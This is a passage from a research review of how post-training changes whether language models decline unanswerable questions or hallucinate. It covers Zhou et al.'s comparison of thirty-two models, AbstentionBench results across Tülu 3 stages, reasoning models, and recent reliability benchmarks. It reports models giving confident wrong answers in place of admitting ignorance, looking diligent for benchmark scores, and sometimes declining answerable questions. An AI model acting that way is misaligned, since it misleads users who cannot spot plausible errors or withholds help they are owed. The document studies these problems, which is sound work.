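# How far post-training stops language models from completing text when they should decline

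## Base models, post-training and the ways a model can fail to answer

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers build one in two phases. In pretraining, they adjust the program's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts a very large body of text well. The result is a base model. In post-training, they adjust the weights further so that the program answers questions, follows instructions and turns down some requests. A base model tends to continue any text with whatever is likely to follow, whether or not it is true; this is the completion tendency. When a question asks for a fact about which the model has no reliable information, a likely continuation is often a fluent, specific and wrong answer, called a hallucination. The alternative is to decline, which means giving no answer and saying so. Researchers have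 measured how far post-training moves models from guessing to declining, and their findings are mixed.

### Next-token prediction

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, an introduction to language models for researchers, gives the example of the phrase "The study found that": a model might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and smaller probabilities to thousands of other tokens. During pretraining the text itself supplies the correct answer, because the next token is already there. The training procedure compares the model's probabilities with that token and changes the weights so as to make it more probable. For a text with tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the quantity that training reduces is the cross-entropy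 loss,

L = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

A token that the model assigned a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the training loss, and one that it assigned 0.01 adds about 4.6. The loss has no term for truth, so a false sentence in the training text contributes in the same way as a true one.

To generate text, the program selects a token, appends it to the text so far and computes probabilities for the next one. It repeats these steps until it selects a token that marks the end or reaches a length limit. It can take the most probable token every time, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. With random draws, the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on another.

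A base model continues a question as it would any other text. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which the prompt "What is the capital of France?" is followed by "What is the capital of Germany? What is the capital of Italy?", because quiz questions in the training data are usually followed by more quiz questions. Barolo recorded the same behaviour when comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of Ministral-3-3B, a small open model. The base version continued the instruction as if it were a passage of prose, while the tuned version responded to it. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave an earlier example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). He said that if GPT-3 were asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might produce explanations of gravity, relativity and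 the Big Bang, as a web page containing that sentence might.

According to *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), a base model given a question usually repeats it, adds further questions, supplies background, or answers in a form that people find unhelpful. Only the last of these contains an answer, and none is an admission of ignorance. Text that neither answers nor declines the question is non-conforming output.

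Newer base models fit this picture less well. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 mathematics questions to six base models and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response answered the question or merely continued the text. Given the bare question, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models answered every time, while DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest answering rate. The researchers then put the question in a template that presents it as part of a conversation between a user and an assistant. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often, with no change to their weights, because an answer is the likely continuation of such a conversation. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers had pretrained on questions joined to their answers, and *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) likewise attributes the Qwen models' ability to follow instructions to heavy use of synthetic data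 in pretraining. Base models therefore differ in how much training on questions and answers they have already had, and a before-and-after comparison that starts from a model like Qwen2.5 will understate the effect of that training.

### The stages of post-training

Instruction tuning, usually the first step of post-training, uses the same loss function as pretraining but different text. Developers collect requests paired with good responses, such as "Explain photosynthesis in simple terms" with a clear explanation, and train the model to predict the responses. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) says that the model still completes text, but training has conditioned it more strongly to complete a question with an answer. The examples can include refusals of harmful requests, and they include "I don't know" only if someone adds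 it. Barolo says that InstructGPT, the instruction-following version of GPT-3, was trained on roughly 13,000 written demonstrations, and that later systems often use millions, many of them synthetic.

In preference training, people or other models judge which of two or more responses is better. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes one version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Labelers ranked several outputs for the same prompt. OpenAI trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict those rankings, then adjusted the language model's weights to make outputs with high predicted scores more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the reward model and adjusts the weights directly from the comparisons. Both methods depend on the judges' preferences, so if judges prefer a confident answer to an admission of ignorance,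 training makes confident answers more probable.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers replaces the judge with a program. The model produces several complete attempts at a task, the program checks whether the mathematical result matches or the software tests pass, and training raises the probability of the moves that led to success. Both forms of reinforcement learning fit one objective, which Liu and colleagues write as the average, over questions q and responses o, of

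R(q, o) − β · KL(new model ‖ reference model).

R is the score of the response. The KL term measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Developers usually keep β above zero when they use a learned reward model, because its scores become unreliable for text unlike its training data. A program that checks answers doesn't have this problem, so Liu and colleagues set β to zero.

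Verma attributes the order to cost. Instruction tuning is cheap and stable, and it teaches the model to produce attempts that are well-formed enough to grade during reinforcement learning. If every attempt scores zero, there is nothing to reinforce. Some developers repeat stages. DeepSeek alternated instruction tuning and reinforcement learning twice to train DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from 2025. Projects that have a program to check the answers often skip preference training.

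Instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning all change the weights that pretraining set. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, calls it a mistake to picture them as a detachable layer over a neutral core. An output filter is a separate check that leaves the weights unchanged. It blocks or replaces a response after the model has produced it, and an operator can sometimes remove it without retraining the model. DeepSeek-R1 is censored in both ways. In the official app, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite responses on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Some of the censorship is also in the weights, and independent groups had to retrain or edit the model to reduce it. Outsiders cannot easily tell which mechanism produced a closed model's refusal, so researchers who test a commercial product may attribute a filter's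 effect to post-training.

### Declining, refusing and hedging

A model may decline to give the birthday of an obscure town councillor because it has no reliable information. It may also refuse, for safety reasons, to explain how to make a nerve agent, even though its weights contain much of the relevant chemistry. Both responses can begin with "I can't help with that", so a count based on key phrases may mix them up. What follows is mainly about declining for lack of knowledge, and covers safety refusals chiefly where they might be mistaken for it.

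In *Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on abstention, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) formalize the difference by scoring a question and a proposed answer on three scales from 0 to 1: whether the question is answerable, how confident the model is in its answer, and whether the question and answer accord with human values. An ideal system withholds its answer entirely if any score is 0 and gives it in full if all are 1. For scores in between, the designer chooses a rule for combining them. The model should decline when its confidence is low and give a safety refusal when the score for human values is low. Questions that nobody could answer, such as those with a false premise or missing information, score low on answerability, and a model may need to decline them however much it has learned.

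Knowledge-based and safety-based refusals are only partly separate inside the models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared matched prompts in open-weight models and found that both kinds share a commitment to refuse, while features specific to each kind emerge sharply in the final layers. If this holds outside the experiment's controlled, single-turn setting, training a model to refuse dangerous requests could also affect how often it declines factual ones. The finding does not establish in which direction or by how much.

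A model hedges when it gives an answer but expresses doubt about it, as in "I think it was 1911, but I'm not sure." Wen and colleagues treat such responses as partial abstention. Here it is more useful to separate hedging from declining, because a hedged answer still makes a claim that can be wrong.

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The model may state its confidence in words, or a researcher may compute it from token probabilities. Good calibration lets a developer set a confidence threshold and have the system withhold every answer below it, but calibration alone does not make a model decline. Suppose a model answers 100 hard questions with 30% confidence in each and gets 30 right. It is perfectly calibrated on that set, but it has still given 70 wrong answers. With a threshold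 of 50%, it would have declined all 100 questions and lost the 30 correct answers too.

### Counting wrong answers

A comparison of thirty-two models before and after post-training classifies each response as correct (c), declined or non-conforming (a), or wrong (i), and the three shares add up to 100%. The wrong-answer share, i/(a+i), is the fraction of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer.

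| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30 | 50 |
| Declined or non-conforming | 50 | 5 |
| Wrong | 20 | 45 |
| Wrong-answer share, i/(a+i) | 20/70 = 29% | 45/50 = 90% |
| Wrong answers among all questions | 20/100 = 20% | 45/100 = 45% |
| Wrong answers among attempted answers, i/(c+i) | 20/50 = 40% | 45/95 = 47% |

Model B is both more accurate and more often wrong than Model A because it declines 45 fewer questions, giving 20 more correct answers and 25 more wrong ones. Each of the last three rows could be published as a "hallucination rate", so readers need to know the denominator to interpret such a figure. B looks about three times as bad as A by the wrong-answer share, a little over twice as bad by the share of all questions, and only slightly worse by the share of attempted answers.

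The wrong-answer share covers only what a model does when it lacks the right answer, so it is the natural measure of declining but a poor measure of how often users meet errors. A model that gets 95 questions right, declines none and errs on 5 has a wrong-answer share of 100%, yet most people would rather use it than model A. A model that declines every question scores 0%, the best possible score.

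The middle category can also mislead because it combines "I don't know" responses with extra quiz questions. Wen and colleagues class ignoring the question as a failure to follow instructions, not as abstention. Suppose a base model gives 50 non-conforming responses out of 100, none of them an "I don't know", and its post-trained version gives no non-conforming responses. The category shrinks by 50, which may look as though post-training has made the model stop declining, even though neither version ever declined. A fall in this category is evidence about declining only to the extent that the base model's responses in it were real refusals to answer.

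The first question is whether models decline more after post-training than before it. Where they do not, a report must explain why the tendency to complete text persists through several rounds of training meant to turn a text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI reported in 2022 that its post-training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, yet its labelers preferred the outputs of a post-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The labelers were judging how well the outputs followed instructions, so their preference does not show whether larger models and more pretraining data would reduce wrong answers more than post-training does.

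## Thirty-two models compared before and after post-training

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, September 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues compared ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from BigScience, an open research project. Seventeen were base models and fifteen had gone through some form of post-training. The post-trained models gave more correct answers than the base models, but also more wrong ones, because they left far fewer questions unanswered. The newest models in the study date from 2023, so its results describe an early period of post-training.

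### Models, questions and scoring

| Family | Base models | Post-trained models | Type of post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-3 ada, babbage, curie and davinci (350 million to 175 billion parameters) | text-davinci-001, -002 and -003; GPT-3.5-turbo; two builds of GPT-4 | Fine-tuning on human demonstrations and selected model outputs for 001 and 002; RLHF for the others; output moderation for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 |
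| LLaMA | Four sizes of LLaMA (7 to 65 billion); three sizes of LLaMA-2 (7, 13 and 70 billion) | LLaMA-2-chat in the same three sizes | RLHF and safety training |
| BLOOM | Six sizes (560 million to 176 billion) | BLOOMz in the same six sizes | Instruction tuning on many tasks |

Only LLaMA-2 and BLOOM come in exact pairs, nine in total, in which the base and post-trained versions have the same pretraining and the same number of parameters (individual weights), the usual measure of a model's size. The study lists no figures for the data or computation behind OpenAI's later models, so comparing GPT-3 with GPT-4 can't separate the effect of post-training from the effects of OpenAI's other changes.

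Each model worked through five tasks.

| Task | Number of questions | Measure of difficulty | Example, with the share of people expected to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3,142 | Number of carry operations | 24427 + 7120 (35%) |
| Anagrams | 1,570 | Number of letters | "ngiotuq" (50%) |
| City geography | 2,341 | How little known the city is | The largest city less than 98 km from Altea (93%) |
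| Science | 1,000 basic and 544 graduate-level | Human ratings | What shining a light through a diamond can do (37%) |
| Text transformations | 730, of 73 kinds | Length of the texts and number of edits between them | Giving the domain of an email address (39%) |

The percentages come from a survey. Zhou and colleagues recruited participants online, asked them how hard they expected sample questions to be, and used the responses to convert each measure of difficulty to a common scale with a logistic curve, which can be written as

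d = 100 / (1 + e^(−k(f − f₀))).

Here f is the task's own measure, such as the number of letters in an anagram, k and f₀ are constants fitted to the survey, and d is the percentage of people expected to fail. In the published examples, d is 18% for a three-letter anagram, 50% for a seven-letter one and 97% for a sixteen-letter one, so each extra letter multiplies the expected odds of failure by about 1.5. Most participants were not experts, and d reflects how hard they expected a task to be for people, not how hard it is for a computer. For example, naming the largest city less than 27 km from Toronto has a d of 92%.

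The researchers put every question to every model in 15 wordings, taken from or modelled on textbooks, exams, scientific literature and the internet. Some wordings were requests, such as "Make the addition of 24427 and 7120." Others were unfinished sentences that ended where the answer should begin, which ought to suit a base model better. Each model always output the most probable next token and received no system prompt (standing instructions that an operator can place before a conversation). This produced about 4.2 million responses, too many to read, so the researchers wrote pattern-matching rules to classify each one as correct, incorrect or avoidant.

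Avoidance, in their usage, is broader than declining. It includes admissions of ignorance and refusals on ethical grounds, but also non-conforming output.

### More answers, right and wrong

In all three families, the larger and post-trained models were correct more often. Post-trained models also gave a markedly higher share of wrong answers than base models, as avoidance fell. In the GPT series, avoidance dropped sharply between GPT-3 ada, the smallest base model, and text-davinci-003, the first of the ten GPT models to be trained with RLHF. It rose slightly in GPT-3.5-turbo and then almost disappeared in GPT-4. Avoidance also fell in the LLaMA family, but by less.

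Post-trained models were also steadier across wordings. To measure this, Zhou and colleagues took a question and a wording that a model had answered correctly, and calculated the probability that it would also be correct with another wording of the same question. They did the same for questions that it had not answered correctly, and averaged the two:

s = ½ [P(correct again | correct) + P(not correct again | not correct)].

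The value of s is 0.5 if every question has the same chance of success and the wording decides the outcome, and 1 if all 15 wordings of a question always succeed or fail together. A model that reliably gives the wrong answer to a question therefore counts as stable on it. The base models' results varied widely with wording, even on a task as unambiguous as addition, and GPT-3 davinci and the LLaMA base models could solve some easy questions only with certain wordings. The post-trained models were less sensitive to wording, but some sensitivity remained at every level of difficulty.

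A user could work safely with a model that was always right up to some level of difficulty and declined everything beyond it, but none of the 32 models did this. They were less accurate on questions that people considered harder, but they also made mistakes on the easiest ones. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct at the lowest level of difficulty on any task, after scores on the multiple-choice science questions were corrected for lucky guesses. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mostly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. The exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

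The models also did not generally decline more often as questions got harder. Avoidance rose with difficulty only for the last three GPT models on anagrams, geography and science, and for a few LLaMA models on anagrams and science, and even these correlations were weak. Elsewhere, avoidance sometimes rose at first and then levelled off, while errors kept increasing. A model asked to add two 100-digit numbers could have said it was unable to, but it usually gave a long, incorrect number instead.

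### Whether people notice the errors

Wrong answers do less harm if users recognize them. In a second survey, Zhou and colleagues showed people questions with the models' responses and asked whether each response was correct, incorrect or avoidant, or whether they were unsure. Participants often marked wrong answers as correct, even on questions they recognized as difficult. These mistakes were rare enough to suggest a safe range only for easy sums and a broader set of anagrams, both of which are simple to check. A person can verify that a word uses the right letters without being able to solve the anagram, but has no similarly easy way to check the population of towns near Altea.

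According to SiliconANGLE's *Study* (2024), participants made this mistake for about 10% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones. Futurism reported the same range without breaking it down by difficulty. It is unclear from either article whether these are percentages of the wrong answers or of all the answers shown, so they are best treated as rough. Specialists checking answers in their own field might do better than the survey's participants.

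The wording of an answer gives a reader little help in judging whether it is right, at least in more recent models. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Using hedges to separate right answers from wrong ones scored 0.56, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Of the answers without a hedge, 40.2% were wrong.

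### Scale and post-training separated

The largest post-trained models had more pretraining and more post-training than GPT-3 ada, so the overall trend cannot show which caused the fall in avoidance. To separate the two effects, Zhou and colleagues plotted the shares of avoidant and wrong answers against training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual arithmetic steps of training. They included 26 models, made up of the LLaMA and BLOOM families and the four GPT-3 base models, and drew separate trends for base and post-trained versions.

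The exact pairs give the clearest comparison for post-training because the two models in each pair used almost the same compute. BLOOM-176b took 5.77 × 10²³ FLOPs to train, and BLOOMz-176b took 5.91 × 10²³, about 2% more. The study lists the same compute for each LLaMA-2 model and its chat version. A small amount of further training was enough to make the models avoid far fewer questions and give many more wrong answers.

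Scale on its own had a similar effect. Base models trained with more compute gave more correct answers and considerably more wrong ones. Post-trained models also gave more correct answers as they scaled, but their wrong answers did not decrease. Because the correct, avoidant and wrong shares add up to 100%, the larger models' gains in correct answers on these tasks must have come from avoiding fewer questions.

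The wrong-answer share, i/(a+i), increased strongly with scale. Zhou and colleagues call this ultracrepidarianism, an old word for giving opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge. Part of such an increase can come from accuracy alone, because the denominator a+i is everything except the correct answers and so shrinks as a model improves. Suppose a model gives 40% wrong answers and 20% correct ones, and a larger version gives 40% wrong and 40% correct. The wrong-answer share rises from 40/80, or 50%, to 40/60, or 67%, although users see no more wrong answers. This explains only part of the increase for the base models, because their wrong answers also increased as a share of all questions.

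The trend for post-trained models rests on nine points, six from BLOOMz and three from LLaMA-2-chat. The LLaMA-2-chat models cover only a tenfold range of compute, while the BLOOM models cover a more than three-hundredfold range. Every BLOOM model saw between 350 and 366 billion tokens in pretraining, so differences in compute within that family come almost entirely from parameter count, and the analysis provides little evidence about the effect of more data. The largest BLOOM pair is also slightly mismatched, because the researchers compressed the BLOOMz weights to fit their own hardware but ran the base version through an outside service. Newer studies of model size cover a wider range of training.

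### What the lost avoidance consisted of

Zhou and colleagues report that the base models tended to produce non-conforming output, which did not answer the question. Post-training therefore often replaced a non-answer with an attempted answer, sometimes a correct one, so the fall in avoidance does not only reflect a loss of caution.

The avoidant responses that remained after post-training shifted from non-conforming output towards admissions of ignorance. The researchers call this a positive trend, but add that it was inconsistent and too small to make up for the overall drop in avoidance. Post-training may thus have taught some models to decline in words for the first time.

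The base models' avoidance also depended on the prompt format. The researchers posed each question without solved examples or a conversation template. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, templates raised the answering rate of Llama and DeepSeek base models without changing any weights. A similar template here would probably have reduced the base models' avoidance and made the effect of post-training look smaller.

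The questions may have had the opposite bias for post-trained models. Published examples of the text-transformation task include an instruction to produce only the requested output, so a model that follows it can't explain that it is unable to do the task. The published science questions list possible answers, but "I don't know" isn't one of them. A model that got better at following instructions would decline such questions less often, even if its readiness to admit ignorance stayed the same.

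Two findings survive these objections. First, post-trained models did not decline more on harder questions. This compares easy and hard questions within the same model, so it doesn't depend on how the base models behaved. Second, errors became harder for users to see. Nobody mistakes a page of irrelevant quiz questions for the answer, but a specific and plausible wrong answer can pass unnoticed. Whether that is a net loss depends on the use. Someone brainstorming crossword clues may prefer a model that always tries, while a pharmacist checking a dose would not. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) uses Zhou and colleagues' results to illustrate that an accuracy score cannot show whether a non-answer is acceptable for a particular service, or whether the people checking its output catch the errors.

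The study's term "shaping up" also covers the moderation of outputs, along with instruction tuning and human feedback, and the study lists moderation for GPT-3.5-turbo and both builds of GPT-4. The researchers used these models through OpenAI's interface and had no unfiltered versions for comparison, so they could not measure what the filters did. Filters that withhold responses would normally increase avoidance, so they are unlikely to explain why GPT-4 almost never avoids answering. They could have contributed to the slight increase in avoidance in GPT-3.5-turbo, the first of the GPT models with moderation, though sums and anagrams seldom trigger safety rules. The study lists no output filter for the LLaMA-2 and BLOOM pairs, so training is the most likely cause of the change in those models.

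### The incentive to look diligent

Zhou and colleagues suggest that larger and post-trained models behave this way because of what developers aimed for, not because they have to. Developers wanted high scores on benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, and a model can raise its score by getting more questions right even if it is unreliable on easy ones. Developers also wanted models to look diligent by always giving a meaningful response, even at the risk of being wrong. The researchers add, citing OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, that post-training had usually penalized answers that hedged or appeared uncertain. Their separate explanation for the failures on easy questions is that newer pretraining data contains more difficult and sophisticated examples, which can dominate the training loss.

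They also cite Anthropic's 2022 paper on Constitutional AI, a method of training with feedback from other models, as an example of developers building assistants that are "never evasive". That paper was mainly about harmful requests and aimed for an assistant that would explain its objections instead of dodging the subject, so it is weak evidence of how developers wanted models to treat questions the models could not answer.

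The study compared finished models without varying what the training rewarded, so it did not test whether rewards for looking diligent make models avoid fewer questions. Its BLOOM pairs suggest that such rewards are not the whole cause. BLOOMz had instruction tuning on many tasks but no preference training, which could have penalized it for sounding unsure, and it still avoided fewer questions than its base version. Training on examples that pair each request with an answer may be enough to reduce avoidance. Preference training and benchmark scoring could then strengthen the habit of answering, since guessing is the better strategy under a scoring rule that gives no credit for "I don't know".

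Zhou and colleagues propose that developers collect much larger sets of human judgements about which questions are hard and which responses are wrong, and use them to train models towards a suitable level of avoidance instead of none. For medicine and other critical fields, they suggest models with a built-in option to reject a question, or a separate AI supervisor. In a quote published by Futurism, José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, described a simpler version in which a chatbot says it doesn't know whenever a question passes some threshold of difficulty. This would help only if the questions above the threshold were the ones the model was likely to get wrong. The models generally made more errors on questions that people find harder, but no range of easy questions was free of errors.

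### Later models

The models were already old when the study appeared, as several outside researchers pointed out in comments collected in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024). Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid noted that *Nature* had received the paper in June 2023. He thought its conclusions probably extended to GPT-4o and Llama 3, which used a similar approach, but not necessarily to OpenAI's o1 series, which generates a long chain of reasoning before it answers. When he tried o1-preview on the paper's example prompts, it did significantly better on problems that GPT-4 had failed. Andreas Kaltenbrunner of the Open University of Catalonia objected to the choice of tasks, saying that anagrams, long sums and distances between cities are particularly difficult for language models and that few people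 use the models for these tasks.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues published their own informal checks of o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. In one, o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". To see whether the models would decline to answer, the researchers used questions from the hardest 1% of each task. The two o1 models often spent from 50 to more than 140 seconds on such a question and then gave a wrong answer, without saying that they couldn't solve it. The researchers describe the examples as anecdotal and chose them to illustrate failures, so the examples show that the behaviour had not disappeared, but not how common it was. The team's press release, AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, presents the same problems in o1 and Claude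 3.5 Sonnet as a finding and omits that caveat.

More systematic work has confirmed that capable models still fail at easy questions. Because incorrect answer keys make even a perfect model look unreliable, *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) removed mistakes and ambiguities from a set of simple benchmarks and checked every remaining error by hand. Some errors came from the benchmarks themselves, but almost every frontier model still made mistakes on almost every cleaned benchmark.

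Google DeepMind released a test of this kind in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) describes 544 prompts that most people should find easy, some in text and some with images. In one, the model sees a group of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four closely related variants. The researchers tested 18 models and compared their lenient and strict scores. A model gets credit on the lenient score if it succeeds at least once in several attempts, but on the strict score only if it succeeds consistently across repeated runs and variants.

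The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. All five reached 100% on the lenient family score, so every family was within their ability. On the strict family score they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the two family scores differed by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

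Occasional, independent errors would explain much of the drop in the best models. A model that is right 98% of the time gets four questions in a row right about 92% of the time (0.98⁴). The rates also do not apply to easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models from early 2026 had failed it at least once in four tries. They also required that a failure look absurd to a person. The exam is a collection of known weak spots, and 73% of the wrong answers were on visual perception, which Zhou and colleagues did not test. Giving models more time to reason helped far more on text and symbolic tasks than on images. The exam does support the earlier finding that a model can be highly accurate without having a range of questions on which it never fails. But its headline scores count correct answers, so they do not show whether a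 model that could not see the answer would admit it.

Models have also become less sensitive to wording, but it still affects them. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested models on instructions and subtly altered versions of them, then compared each model's ordinary accuracy with a stricter score for handling the whole set. The stricter score was 18.3% lower for GPT-5, the most reliable model tested, and 61.8% lower for the worst. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same developer. Llama 3.3 and Llama 3.1 both have 70 billion parameters, but they scored 71.0 and 57.1 on the stricter measure, so training methods matter as well as size.

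GPT-4 almost never avoided answering, but some leading models now decline often. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight current models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science that also allowed them to abstain. When the correct answer was among the choices, OpenAI's three models had both the lowest and the highest abstention rates. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained in 0.2% of responses and ChatGPT Astra in 63.0%. The Gemini models abstained in 6.0% to 6.4% and the Claude models in 36.1% to 48.5%.

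The benchmark then removed the correct answer, leaving only wrong choices. A model that could detect when it lacked a good answer should have abstained much more often, but the abstention rate rose by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, averaging about 5. For six of the eight models, the increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

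## Declining and hedging at each stage of post-training

Some developers publish checkpoints, copies of a model saved after each stage of training. Researchers can put the same questions to every checkpoint and see where the model's readiness to decline changed, which the comparison of thirty-two finished models could not show. Checkpoints from 2024 and later show that post-training can make a model decline unanswerable questions more often, and that preference training tends to make a model overconfident on answerable ones.

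### Questions without an answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, mixed with answerable ones. It sorted the unanswerable questions into six overlapping kinds.

| Kind | Why a definite answer is inappropriate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody knows | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics |
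| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | When George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since pretraining | The current audience score of a television series |
| Subjective | The answer depends on one's point of view | Who is the most innovative living inventor |
| Underspecified context | The background leaves out a necessary fact | Which of two students wants to study science, when the text says only that both saw a counsellor |
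| Underspecified intent | The user's meaning is unclear | When "we" last missed a basketball tournament, with no team named |

The researchers made some of the questions with underspecified context by taking ordinary maths and science problems and deleting everything before the final question. One asks how fast a ladder is sliding without giving its length.

Another model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, judged whether each response was an abstention. Abstentions included "I don't know", requests for clarification, corrections of a false premise and answers with a clear caveat, so the scores combine declining with some hedging. The judge agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample of responses. Its prompt included the label showing whether abstention was appropriate, with a warning that the label could be wrong. Seeing the label may have biased some borderline verdicts towards the expected result.

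Recall is the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines. Precision is the share of the questions it declines that are unanswerable. Suppose a test has 40 unanswerable questions and 60 answerable ones, and a model declines 24 of the unanswerable questions and 6 of the answerable ones. Its recall is 24/40, or 60%, and its precision is 24/30, or 80%. A model that declined every question would have 100% recall but 40% precision. Kirichenko and colleagues focus on recall because precision was close to 100% for most models on most of the datasets.

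### The stages of Tülu 3

Tülu 3 is a series of open models that the Allen Institute for AI built from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. The institute published a checkpoint after each stage of post-training: instruction tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The table gives Kirichenko and colleagues' averages for these checkpoints, with Meta's own post-trained versions for comparison. Accuracy is measured on the answerable questions.

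| Model | Accuracy, 8 billion parameters | Recall, 8 billion | Accuracy, 70 billion | Recall, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 42% | 44% | 50% | 49% |
| Tülu 3 after instruction tuning | 65% | 43% | 70% | 57% |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 74% | 53% | 79% | 67% |
| Tülu 3 after reinforcement learning | 75% | 51% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct (Meta) | 70% | 66% | 74% | 64% |

In the larger model, instruction tuning raised recall by 8 percentage points and DPO raised it by another 10. In the smaller one, the average did not improve until DPO. Kirichenko and colleagues report that instruction tuning helped the smaller model with most kinds of question, but recall dropped sharply on questions with underspecified context. Those make up 12 of the benchmark's 30 datasets and subsets, which probably explains why the average stayed flat. They suspect that Tülu's training data contained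 few questions of this kind, which would have given the model little practice at noticing missing information.

Reinforcement learning then lowered recall by 2 points in the smaller model and 1 point in the larger. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that rewarding clear-cut correct answers makes a model more likely to answer uncertain questions too. The drops are small for a test with random sampling and an imperfect judge, so on their own they are weak evidence for this.

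The gains from the earlier stages are hard to interpret for two reasons. Tülu's training data included examples from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should not simply fulfil, and AbstentionBench takes some of its questions from the same dataset, so part of the improvement may come from familiarity with that style of question. The base models' scores are also uncertain, because the judge had to label every response as an abstention or not, including non-conforming output that fits neither label.

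Meta trained its Instruct models with several rounds of instruction tuning and DPO. At 8 billion parameters, recall rose by 22 points over the base model, compared with 7 for the finished Tülu model. Both models started from the same weights, so the difference comes from post-training alone. Evidently, similar methods can differ considerably in how often they lead models to decline. Underspecified context remained difficult for Meta's models too.

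Size had little effect on recall. Llama 3.1 Instruct scored 66% with 8 billion parameters, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion.

### Reasoning models

Training for long chains of reasoning had a much larger effect than Tülu's last stage. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two open reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from. Recall fell from 66% for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to 46% for DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B, and from 71% for Qwen2.5 32B Instruct to 43% for s1.1 32B, an average drop of 24 points. Both reasoning models were nevertheless more accurate than the originals on answerable questions.

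In its reasoning on the ladder problem, s1.1 noted several times that the ladder's length was missing. It tried lengths of 5 and 6 metres, attempted to work backwards from the multiple-choice options, and finally answered 6√2 metres per second. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of uncertainty in the reasoning than in the final answers. As they raised the limit on s1.1's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens, accuracy rose, while recall stayed level or fell.

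The test procedure may account for part of the drop. When a reasoning model finished reasoning, the researchers added the words "Final Answer" before it continued. After those words, an answer is more likely to follow than a remark about missing information. OpenAI's o1, which the researchers could use only through OpenAI's interface, had a recall of 66%, close to GPT-4o's 69%. Changing o1's reasoning effort had no consistent effect.

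Reinforcement learning does not have to reduce declining either. R1 Distill was trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, so its low recall is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a small model rewarded for declining as well as for answering correctly, and both increased during training.

### Declining too often

High recall is useful only if a model still answers the questions it can. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looks for cases in which models decline without good reason. It uses 1,000 logic problems from two datasets, FLD and FOLIO. Each problem gives premises and a conclusion that is definitely true or false. Three commercial models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) first chose between "True" and "False", then worked through the same problems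 with "Unknown" as a third option.

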